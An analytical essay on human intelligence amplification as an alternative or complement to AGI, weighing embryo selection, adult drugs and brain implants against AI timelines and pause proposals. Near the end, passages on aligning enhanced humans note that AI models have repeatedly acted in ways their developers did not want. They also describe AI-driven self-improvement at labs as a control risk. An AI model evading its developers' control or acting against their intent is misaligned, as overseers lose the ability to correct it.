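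Embryo selection would be a weaker legal precedent for editing than it looks. American parents can already select embryos for IQ, but selection only chooses among existing embryos, while editing makes changes that later generations inherit. Laws in most developed countries treat the two very differently. In 2025, China's government issued rules that allow some manipulation of human reproductive cells under official supervision. In the United States, Congress has barred federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide its direction. Preventive and another startup, Manhattan Genomics, say they want to prevent disease, not raise intelligence. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she wouldn't take them at their word.

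If selection for IQ visibly worked, such companies would have a proven market for edits to the same variants, and a good reason to drop their restraint. But the market has not responded that strongly so far. The embryo-editing company Bootstrap Bio ran out of money while two other companies were already selling selection for IQ. *SFF's HSEE grant round* invited proposals on intelligence amplification before any weak method had won over the public. Some funders are evidently interested without a weak method to persuade them, and a weak method may not be enough to persuade others.

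### Weak methods that lead nowhere

Benson-Tilsen thinks that most weak methods, with the exception of embryo selection, would teach researchers almost nothing about strong ones. If increasing blood flow to the brain made people slightly smarter, researchers couldn't expect the gains to continue as they increased it further. Electrical stimulation through the scalp affects large areas of the brain in a few crude ways, so even a successful device would reveal little about how to build a precise one. Drugs that raise or lower the brain's chemical signals may all be versions of one approach that can't produce a large improvement. He admits he could be wrong about each of these.

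He also worries that looking for weak methods would take researchers away from strong ones. Given five full-time researchers, he would rather have all five work on strong methods than have four do so while the fifth is "bothering the other 4 to take piracetam", a drug some people take in the hope of thinking better. The fifth would have to make each of the other four 25% more productive to make up for the lost work. With 16 researchers, the one who switched would only have to make the other 15 about 7% more productive, and he thinks the sixteenth person perhaps should switch. He suspects that weak methods also attract people who have found strong ones too hard, and he would rather those people tried strong methods again.

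This argument weakens the caveat less than it seems to. A search for weak methods takes researchers away from strong ones, but a success that the public could see would bring in new researchers, and the field is so small that a handful of them would make up the loss. The danger is a long search that finds nothing, or finds a working method that nobody outside the field believes in.

Researchers could use an early version of a method for adults to think a little better while they worked on the next one. Benson-Tilsen counts the lack of this advantage as a real drawback of his own focus on embryos. Medical research may also produce some of the technology for other purposes. Companies make brain implants for people with paralysis or blindness, and scientists are trying to treat Parkinson's disease with transplanted stem cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks extra money for HIA achieves the most where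 medical research will do nearly all of the work but stop slightly short of what enhancement needs.

### The arithmetic of rare ability

Bringing strong methods forward could matter far more than anything the users of a weak method do. Benson-Tilsen makes this point by counting people with an IQ of 160 or more, which is 4 SDs above the mean. On a bell curve, a method multiplies their number by:

1 + u × (Q(4 − d) / Q(4) − 1)

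Here u is the share of people who use the method, d is the gain in SDs, and Q(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than x SDs above the mean.

A gain of 0.5 SD, or 7.5 points, would make people with an IQ of 160 or more about 7.3 times as common among users. About one person in 31,600 has an IQ that high without the gain, while about one in 4,300 has an IQ of at least 152.5 and would reach 160 with it. If 10% of the population used the method, the total number of people at 160 or above would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 1.6, times the original number.

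A gain of 3 SDs would lift everyone who started at 115 or above, about one person in six, to at least 160. People at that level would be about 5,000 times as common among users as before. Even if only 1% of the population used the method, the total number of people at that level would be 0.99 + 0.01 × 5,000, or about 51 times the original number. The strong method would produce as many of them as the weak method does at 10% uptake if only about one person in 7,900 used it.

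The calculation assumes that users are a random sample, that everyone gains equally, and that intelligence follows a bell curve even at the extremes. The first assumption matters a great deal for a weak method, because it adds to the number of people above 160 only when used by those who would otherwise have scored between 152.5 and 160. That number would rise to about 4.2 times its original level if half of those people used the method, but would not rise at all if none did, however many other people became smarter. The second assumption is doubtful for drugs and supplements, which often help most where something was wrong to begin with. The third is hard to check because so few people score above 160.

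### Which AI research would gain

Whether having more people of this kind would be good depends on what they chose to do. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons why they might make AI more dangerous. He does not believe all of these reasons, but a few give him "some real pause".

He expects Blue research, the open-ended theory that needs little equipment, to get the largest direct benefit. Its progress depends on difficult ideas, so smarter researchers would help it more than they would help work limited by money, staff or permits. Clever people also tend to like technical puzzles they can work on alone. Blue researchers currently work in small, scattered groups, and he suggests that better coordination among them could produce a lot of progress at once. He considers this speedup especially bad because Blue research is hard to regulate and, in his view, brings AGI closer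 in the long run.

Red research, meaning the large training runs, depends less on brilliant ideas, but the companies doing it have the money to attract people who have them. Children who benefited from HIA would grow up hearing warnings about AI, but they would also see the salaries these companies pay. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have kept joining Red research while such warnings were circulating. The companies could also deliberately recruit enhanced people, and would probably do it better than regulators or universities.

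Higher intelligence would help regulation less than research, because regulation is mostly not held back by a lack of ideas. Someone has to explain the danger to many people, officials have to find time for it, and governments have to negotiate. Most of the people involved are already alive and would get little or no enhancement from an embryo-based method. If researchers became more capable while regulators stayed the same, regulators might at some point lose control of research altogether, as they have partly lost control of online piracy and tax evasion.

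Better ideas would help alignment, but Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why they might help capabilities research more. A capabilities researcher can try an idea and see whether the system improves. He thinks many of the important alignment problems would appear only in an actual AGI, which nobody can yet study. Successful capabilities ideas also combine easily, since a new training method may work with many designs and datasets. Alignment researchers more often make progress by learning why an approach cannot work. He compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole families of strategies will fail. A newcomer has to understand those results before making a useful attempt.

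So capabilities research can divide its work among many people, while people working on alignment tend to duplicate each other's efforts. He also thinks alignment needs more patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests do not measure well. He concludes that capabilities research benefits from more people who are only somewhat smarter, whereas alignment benefits mainly from more people who are extremely smart.

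The same arithmetic complicates this apparent case against weak methods, which give most of their users a small gain. The table compares a 0.5 SD gain for 10% of people with a 3 SD gain for 1%. It gives the number of people above each level as a multiple of the number without the method.

| IQ level | 0.5 SD gain, 10% of people | 3 SD gain, 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 130 or more | 1.2 | 1.4 |
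| 145 or more | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 160 or more | 1.6 | 51 |
| 175 or more | 2.1 | 795 |

Among a million people, the weak method would lift about 4,400 past an IQ of 130 but only 20 past 160. Still, it would increase the number of exceptional people by a larger proportion. If capabilities research could use anyone above 130 and alignment needed people above 160, the method would enlarge the pool for capabilities by 19% and the pool for alignment by 63%.

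The result changes if alignment needs people more able than anyone alive. In his survey of strong methods, Benson-Tilsen hoped for many people 7 SDs above the mean. The expected number of such people on Earth today is about 0.01. The weak method would raise it to about 0.04, so there would most likely still be none. Capabilities research would still get its 19%, while alignment would get nothing. This case fits Benson-Tilsen's own view that alignment is close to being too hard for any living person. On that view, a weak method helps capabilities unless it leads to a strong one.

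A modest rise in intelligence could do harm even if it helped alignment and capabilities research equally. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if alignment is already losing, speeding up both by the same amount would only make it lose sooner. But AI companies already have coding agents for much of the work that could be divided among extra, fairly clever people. If that continues, 19% more potential recruits would help the companies less than they would have a few years ago.

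### Rivals who hurry

An enhancement method might speed up AI development before making anyone smarter. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI companies could hurry because they feared that enhanced people would replace them or find a way to stop them. A government might do the same if a rival country was developing enhancement and keeping it to itself.

This would be a strange reaction to a gain of 5 points, and AI companies are already racing one another about as hard as they can. A weak method could provoke it only if people took the method as a sign that much stronger ones were coming. They would also have to see it that way for the method to work as an alternative to AGI. A government worried about falling behind could begin an enhancement programme and also spend more on AI in case the programme came too late. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access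 to HIA, which would remove much of countries' fear of one another, but not the companies' fear of being stopped.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that early users of a controversial technology are more likely to be overconfident, keen on technology and dismissive of rules, and that they might pass these attitudes on to their children. A government that ignored international pressure over enhancement might also ignore it over AI. Both points apply to a weak method if it is controversial, as embryo selection is, but hardly at all to a supplement sold in supermarkets.

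A more immediate problem is that AI researchers could take that supplement too. A method for adults would reach them within weeks, because they are well paid, clear thinking helps them in their work, and many live in a region where self-experimentation is common.

A small productivity gain among the remaining capabilities researchers would cancel any slowdown from displacement. If 5% of capabilities researchers left for HIA, the method would need to make those who stayed 5.3% more productive to keep the total amount of research labour unchanged. If only 0.5% left, which is easier to imagine, a gain of 0.5% would be enough. If only one in five of the remaining researchers used the method in that second case, it would need to make those users just 2.5% more productive. These figures do not depend on how well computing power can replace people, because departures and productivity gains both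 change the same supply of labour.

Nobody has measured how much 5 IQ points would add to an AI researcher's output, but it would be surprising if a true gain in general intelligence added less than 0.5%. So the cheap pill for adults, which has the best chance of winning public support for HIA, is also the method most likely to speed up AI directly. Embryo selection avoids this problem until the selected children grow up.

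### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain so that a person can control a machine by thought, and sometimes they send signals back. Their backers often present them as a complement to AI.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called a merger of people and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members cared about one another. He thought people could merge with AI by putting electrodes in their brains or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot. Either way, they would need a powerful AI to merge with.

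Elon Musk gave Neuralink a similar purpose. When the company presented its technology in 2019, he said the long-term aim was a kind of symbiosis with AI, so that people would not be left behind. Its first products are medical. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive its implant, and he used it to move a cursor and play chess on a computer. The implant greatly increased what he could do but did not raise his general intelligence.

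Merge Labs takes its name from the idea. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported its launch in January 2026 with $252 million. OpenAI led the round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the other backers include the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who made his fortune in video games. The company's stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence.

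OpenAI explained in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because brain-computer interfaces would give anyone a natural way "to seamlessly interact with AI". If such a device made people better at solving problems by connecting them to a language model, every improvement in the model would improve the device. Its users would have a personal reason to want faster progress in AI, and its success would advertise OpenAI rather than offer a visible alternative to AGI.

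Benson-Tilsen instead has in mind interfaces that would greatly increase the connections within one brain, or link several people's brains so that they could think together. If either worked, people could get smarter without a language model. But the largest investors want to connect people to AI, and they will probably decide what the companies build first.

Research on the brain could also help AI. Millidge points out that anyone who fully understood the brain's algorithms could run them on a computer and would then have AGI. Devices that read the brain in fine detail could bring scientists somewhat closer to that understanding. Embryo selection carries little of this risk because it uses genetic scores, which are based on variants associated with higher test results and can be used without knowing how the brain reasons.

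### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest reply to all these worries is the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Under this test, someone who opposes raising a trait should say whether lowering it would be better and, if not, why the present level is the best. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen applies the test to the risk of extinction from AI. He argues that making people less smart would not reduce the risk, and that it is hardly plausible that humanity is at exactly the safest level of intelligence now, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

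He does not regard this as a proof, and he gives a counterargument in the second essay. Laws, institutions and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change could weaken a society's ability to control dangerous technology, which would make the present level special after all. This is a good reason to worry about a sudden arrival of geniuses but a very weak one to worry about a gain of a few points over many years, which institutions could adapt to much as they adapted to the spread of secondary schooling.

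His first step is easier to doubt. A less intelligent humanity would presumably have invented computers later and would now be further from AGI. It would also be further from solving alignment, so the delay might bring no benefit. But someone who wants a pause so that politics can catch up has more reason to value the delay. The test compares levels of intelligence, while a weak method would arrive in the middle of a race, so an increase that is good in the long run could still come at a bad time.

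Benson-Tilsen has a more specific reason for optimism, arguing that avoiding disaster takes more understanding than causing one. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is also easier than getting useful power from it. People building AGI can learn from each failure until they succeed, whereas people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt, so they have to work out more in advance. If he is right, extra intelligence should help safety work more. This conflicts with his suggestion that capabilities research makes better use of extra minds, and he has not settled which effect is larger.

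### Whether smarter people would see the danger

*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that smarter capabilities researchers might stop voluntarily. Benson-Tilsen writes that most people who lead this research do not want to kill everyone, and that the smarter they were, the sooner they would realise their work might do so. Someone who intuitively understands exponential growth becomes frightened of an epidemic after the first thousand cases. People recoil from a needle that has been in someone with HIV, though they cannot see the virus, because they understand how it spreads. He thinks a much better understanding of AI could make its dangers feel as immediate.

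He admits that very clever people can deceive themselves, especially when their salaries are at stake, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Enhanced people could also change minds without doing any AI research, through what he calls "proof by intimidation". Researchers today can dismiss critics as not understanding the technology, but that would be harder if there were many obviously smarter and better-informed people and nearly all of them said that nobody should build AGI.

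The best objection came from a commenter under the second essay who was very probably Wei Dai. The commenter had worked in cryptography and assumed an IQ of 145. This fits *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, in which Dai describes starting out in cryptography and guesses at an IQ near the 99.9th percentile, about 146. The commenter wrote that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, yet almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but the commenter no longer accepted that as an excuse. The commenter concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, so HIA could create more hard problems without making humanity any better at choosing which to solve.

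Another participant objected that 11 million was too high because it assumed that the whole world averages 100 on tests scaled to rich and healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the figure would be about a million. If 3,000 people work on AI safety and all of them score above 145, they still make up only 0.3% of the people above 145 by the lower estimate, or 0.03% by the higher one.

But by the same calculation, few of the cleverest people work on AI capabilities either. If 10,000 people do capabilities research, they are at most 1% of the million. More very clever people would therefore mostly mean more doctors, engineers and lawyers. At these rough proportions, the increase would also add about three capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. That ratio is a reason to worry about the balance between the two fields, though neither is likely to gain a large number of people.

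A reply in the thread, probably from Benson-Tilsen, called the question of strategic competence its writer's "most salient crux" and accepted that traits other than IQ might also need attention. Dai's own success suggests what those traits are. Dai credits much of it to self-doubt, learned in a field where others quickly exposed any flaw in a proposal, and to having no employer to please. Dai suspects that overconfidence and institutional pressure have delayed important ideas by years or decades, and that even people with much higher IQs have not been able to make up for them. Genetic enhancement might therefore not be enough without some way to reduce both. In another comment, though, Dai still considers a pause in AI together with genetic enhancement the best bet, with the enhanced people left to work out the philosophy and the safety problems.

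A commenter under Dai's post who works on genetic engineering of embryos thought that raising everyone's IQ by 5 points would probably make the world slightly saner, but that creating a few babies with IQs above 160 was not obviously good. Three of them might work on coordination problems, but the fourth might join OpenAI or Anthropic because capabilities research is more exciting. This argument for a modest gain that everybody shares is attractive because voters and officials would benefit along with researchers. But no current method could raise everyone's IQ by 5 points, and if Dai is right that judgement hardly depends on IQ, doing so would not make people much saner.

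### Whether enhanced people would be safe

A person with 5 extra IQ points would be well within the ordinary range. But if a weak method led to strong ones, society might eventually depend on people far more capable than anyone alive today. Millidge argues that ensuring such people shared everyone else's interests would be harder than aligning AI.

Millidge writes that humans are already known to be selfish, to plot against one another and to grow worse when they gain power. Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied, paused, returned to an earlier version and tested in a simulated world. Its developers also know what data they trained it on, can partly read its reasoning and can change its behaviour through further training, which is not possible with a person either. Each enhanced person would be different, so society would have to ensure that every one of them behaved well, whereas a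 company can copy one well-behaved AI as often as it likes. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years and raise obvious ethical problems.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view, that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem because, unlike AIs, they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* answers Millidge at more length. It argues that if values depend fairly smoothly on how a mind is built, a slightly modified human should have values close to ordinary human ones, while a new kind of mind might have almost any values. Enhanced people would grow up in families, go to school, live under the same laws as their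 neighbours, and need the same air, food and climate. No single company would own them, and each generation would take decades to grow up, giving governments time to react.

Millidge is right that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents have over a child. But that control helps only to the extent that they can use it, and AI models have repeatedly done things their developers neither wanted nor expected. Societies also have thousands of years of practice at living with clever and selfish people. As one commenter on the reply to Millidge put it, if 1% of enhanced people turned out to be psychopaths, the other enhanced people could deal with them.

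## Whether the effect could arrive in time

A child born through embryo selection in 2028 would be about 25 before doing much research, and many forecasters expect AGI long before 2053. This delay is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that enhanced people will solve alignment. It matters less for the claim that a weak method would slow AI, because that claim depends on what everyone else believes, and people could come to believe in a method decades before anyone who benefited from it started working.

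The time until belief is easy to confuse with the time until contribution. The reader who told TsviBT that enhanced children would grow up too late was right about when they could contribute, but TsviBT's reply was about belief.

### How long belief would take

Suppose researchers began a trial of embryo selection in 2027. The first children would be born in 2028 or 2029, and the researchers couldn't test them reliably until they were about 7 to 9. Even then, the results might understate the gain. Haworth and colleagues (2010) pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins and found that genes accounted for 41% of the variation in general intelligence at age 9, but 66% at 17. Few parents would let a lottery decide whether they could choose their embryo, so the researchers might also have to compare families that differ in other ways.

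Researchers could save a few years by testing the children of people who have already paid for selection. A drug or supplement for adults would be much faster to test, but nobody has a good candidate. The table gives rough guesses for both, assuming that money is available and the method works.

| Stage | Embryo selection | Drug or supplement for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | Already done | Unknown |
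| Recruit people and start | 1–2 years, including pregnancy | About 1 year |
| Wait before the main test | 7–9 years | 6–12 months |
| Have a second group confirm the result | 1–2 years, if it started early | 2–3 years |
| Outsiders have good reason to believe | 2036–2040 | 4–5 years after someone finds a candidate |
| The first users contribute | Around 2050 | Almost at once |

With embryo selection, the public could come to believe the method works 10 to 15 years before the children born from it are old enough to contribute, or more than 20 years before if the public accepted the existing sibling studies. With a method for adults there is hardly any gap, because the volunteers in the trial already have jobs.

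People might also believe in a method before anyone had tested it from start to finish. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen writes of putting HIA on a "legibly fast and good trajectory", so a credible plan might be enough. He thinks strong embryo methods probably don't need a full trial, because scientists already know from data on living people which genetic variants matter, and can test most of the stem-cell work in animals. Specialists might accept that, but the public has heard of many treatments that worked in mice and failed in people, and would probably wait to see how the children turned out. The wait would be shorter than for a weak method, because parents and teachers would notice a gain of 45 points without a trial.

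Benson-Tilsen expects a strong method for adults to take decades. Adult brains have lost much of their flexibility, and no large body of data shows which changes to them would help. People might also need months or years after a treatment to develop new ways of thinking, which would make each experiment slow. Brain implants would need many more electrodes, and each tenfold increase might take several years. He says he would probably drop his own work to join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. A weak method for adults faces fewer of these obstacles, but researchers haven't found one yet.

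### What AI could do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

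There is reason for some caution about that projection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. But the latest models are well past the 3-to-30-minute range, so this finding gives little reason to discount their recent gains.

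Data from real work are a bigger problem for the projection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts imply.

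Models are also weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

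A separate METR study, in which METR spent three months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research, probably did more to change forecasts. The main finding was that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

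Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's study. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August,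 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Most of their methods give estimates in 2027, and one gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of the methods use METR's figure for Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues call their most important source. They also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

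Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He puts the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this in the next three years.

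Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these views. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion in capabilities would follow. The doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any large acceleration, but the shortage could still matter later.

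Forecasts are generally moving to earlier dates. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Nearly all of these dates fall before a trial of embryo selection could produce results, though Erdil's median falls at about the same time or slightly later.

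### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen thinks people should not be very confident that AGI is near. For example, he considers it overconfident to put the chance of AGI within 15 years above 80%. In the *FAQ*, he argues that AI models gained most of their skill by copying what people had already worked out and written down. People still need far fewer examples to learn something than AI models do, and he thinks they are much better at forming new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because slow coding never held it back.

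He has held this view for years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) guessed that AGI had a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and put the median date around 2075. He called the numbers little better than made up, and based them on his belief that AGI still needed several major ideas about intelligence.

Recent results fit his argument about copying less well than earlier results did. AI systems have now proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians, so they had no existing proofs to copy. He does allow that AI can gain some skill by training on tasks that a computer can score, and mathematics suits that kind of training well. METR's tests of judgement also support his claim that a gap remains, though they suggest that it is closing.

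METR's study of Anthropic is harder for him to explain. If AI sped up only coding, and coding was not holding research back, the company's progress should not have doubled. He could reply that Anthropic is getting faster at improving the kind of model it already has, while AGI needs different ideas. Nobody can rule that out, but it is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure progress towards ideas nobody has had yet.

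Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is easier to defend than his reasons for it. Erdil's median of 2040 implies about a 50% chance of full automation within 14 years, well below the probability that Benson-Tilsen objects to. But his own 2023 estimate now looks much too low. A weak method also needs a good chance that AGI will take longer than the trials, and uncertainty about short timelines doesn't guarantee that.

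A commenter under the *FAQ* suggested a future between these views. By around 2031, AI might learn to set its own training tasks and so build the next model without people. Each round would still take as long as training a model, so many years might pass before AI could improve itself quickly. Benson-Tilsen called this "a weird middle ground" but did not dismiss it. In that future, a visible alternative would have time to appear, but it would compete with AI that already did most of the world's AI research.

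### What an earlier solution is worth

Benson-Tilsen also argues that HIA is worth pursuing even if AGI is probably close. He supposes that AGI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is then (1 − h)^n. If strong HIA would remove the danger in year 50, humanity survives only if AGI takes at least that long. Moving the solution to year 40 therefore raises the chance of survival by:

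(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

At h = 5%, humanity has a 12.9% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI and a 7.7% chance of reaching year 50, so the ten years change the chance by about 5 percentage points. At h = 10%, they change it by about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen calls 10% "extremely aggressive". It implies a 79% chance of AGI within 15 years, almost exactly the level at which he thinks people become overconfident. The table adds a lower and a higher value of h, and uses the same assumption to show how likely each of the two kinds of trial is to finish before AGI arrives.

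| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait for AGI | No AGI after 5 years, when an adult trial might convince people | No AGI after 12 years, when an embryo trial might | No AGI after 25 years, when selected children start work | Value of strong HIA in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 90% | 78% | 60% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 77% | 54% | 28% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 59% | 28% | 7% | 1.0 point |
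| 30% | 2 years | 17% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00006 points |

Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for AGI corresponds to about a 5% chance of it arriving each year. The AI Futures Project's lowest estimate of the chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 is above 30%, over a period of little more than a year. If the yearly chance were 30%, bringing strong HIA forward by a decade would have about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of saving humanity.

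But few people should be sure which row is right. Someone who thinks there is an 80% probability that the yearly chance is 30%, and a 20% probability that it is 5%, should value the ten years at about 1 point (0.2 × 5.2). Averaging the two rates first would give a yearly chance of 25% and a value of only a thousandth of a point. Almost all the value comes from the possibility that the short forecasts are wrong, which supports Benson-Tilsen's view that even a small doubt about them matters.

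The calculation makes two generous assumptions, that strong HIA is a complete solution from the year it arrives and that any earlier AGI is fatal. It also cannot show whether a weak method would slow AI, because it keeps h the same whether strong HIA arrives in year 40 or year 50. A slowdown would lower h, and someone would have to estimate that reduction separately.

The same model can be used to compare the two benefits in Benson-Tilsen's caveat. He wrote in 2023 that, if only enhanced people could solve alignment, producing them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. With a constant h the two are exactly equal, because either way humanity has to last one year less before help arrives. Displacement would probably delay AI by only days or weeks over two years, and by at most about a year over twenty. If a successful weak method brought strong HIA forward by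 even a year, that would probably be worth more than the displacement.

### Near and distant AGI

If AGI arrives within a few years, a weak method will almost certainly come too late. No embryo trial could produce results by then, and an adult trial could do so only if someone found a good candidate almost immediately. Only existing evidence, such as the sibling studies, could change minds in time, and it has not persuaded many people so far. Benson-Tilsen himself says that if AGI is coming in five years, there is little anyone can do unless alignment turns out to be easy.

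People would also have more urgent things to discuss. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Someone persuaded by that estimate would want to stop AI whether or not embryo selection worked, and a gain of 5 IQ points would be unlikely to change the mind of anyone who rejected the estimate.

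If AGI is decades away, both kinds of trial could finish in time, and students choosing a career in the 2040s would have grown up knowing the results. Strong methods might follow, and the first children to benefit from weak ones would already be adults. But AI would also keep improving, so a modest method that became believable in 2038 would have to compete with 12 more years of AI products and, probably, medical discoveries made with AI. Its supporters would have more time to persuade people, but they might have fewer benefits to promise that AI couldn't also provide.

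Preparing for this future makes practical sense even if it is unlikely. As TsviBT pointed out in 2023, if every donor funds only the projects that look best under the most popular forecast, a project that would produce results in 30 years gets nothing, even if most people think there is some chance it will matter. Long trials suffer most from this, because a trial that has to follow children as they grow up can't make up for a late start with more money.

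### What a pause would be for

A pause would give slow methods time to work. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which is useless in the long run unless someone repairs the hull. He hopes governments can ban large training runs but doubts they can ban theory. Theorists would keep making progress, and a future group might need much less equipment to build AGI. The pause would therefore become harder to enforce each year, and people would need to use the time to find a lasting solution.

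Strong HIA could be that solution, but the pause would have to last 30 to 40 years if scientists needed 10 to 15 years to develop a strong method and the first children needed another 20 to 25 to grow up. Treaties can last that long, as the Montreal Protocol, now almost 40 years old, shows. But its supporters could point to working substitutes within a few years, while supporters of an AI pause might have to wait until the 2060s for similar evidence.

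A weak method could help most once voters had agreed to give up AGI, because they would want to see some progress long before the 2060s. An adult trial could produce results after about five years and an embryo trial after about twelve, and politicians could cite them when opponents asked what the pause was for. The method would only have to show people who had already accepted the pause that waiting was worthwhile, which is much easier than drawing people out of AI companies or outperforming the newest model.

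A pause would also reduce the danger of speeding up AI. If large training runs were illegal, a slightly more productive engineer could not use the extra ability on one. Theorists could still benefit, so some danger would remain.

One objection is that someone has to secure a pause first. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, but replies that work on a pause and work on raising intelligence can go on at the same time. Starting a trial now, instead of waiting ten years for a treaty, can produce results ten years earlier. This supports starting trials early, but it gives little reason to expect them to produce a pause.

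The first steps towards a slowdown came without HIA. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model over worries about safety and self-improvement, and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to news reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then also called for a slower pace, but didn't commit to specific measures. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Fear of what AI might do seems to be the main motive, and people who are frightened enough may support a pause without an alternative. But they may find it harder to support one for 30 years out of fear alone, especially if nothing terrible happens.

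### Whether AI would deliver enhancement first

AI might also make the effort unnecessary. A commenter under TsviBT's post thought building a safe, aligned AI should come before spending decades on HIA, because that AI could then develop ways to raise human intelligence faster and more safely than people could.

Benson-Tilsen answers in the *FAQ* that alignment is the hard part. He says the reason to build an aligned AGI is to get more intelligence than humanity has now. If people can't yet align an AGI, they can't use it to become smart enough to do so. The commenter's plan works well for someone who expects alignment to succeed in time, but such a person has little reason to want AI development slowed.

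AI that falls short of AGI is a more serious rival. It could help scientists analyse genetic data, plan stem-cell experiments and search for drugs without any breakthrough in alignment. A pause that banned only more capable systems would leave scientists free to use it. Such AI would speed up laboratory work far more than trials, because children would still take years to grow up and drug trials would still have to follow volunteers for months. It might help most in the search for an adult method, because nobody knows how to find a candidate.

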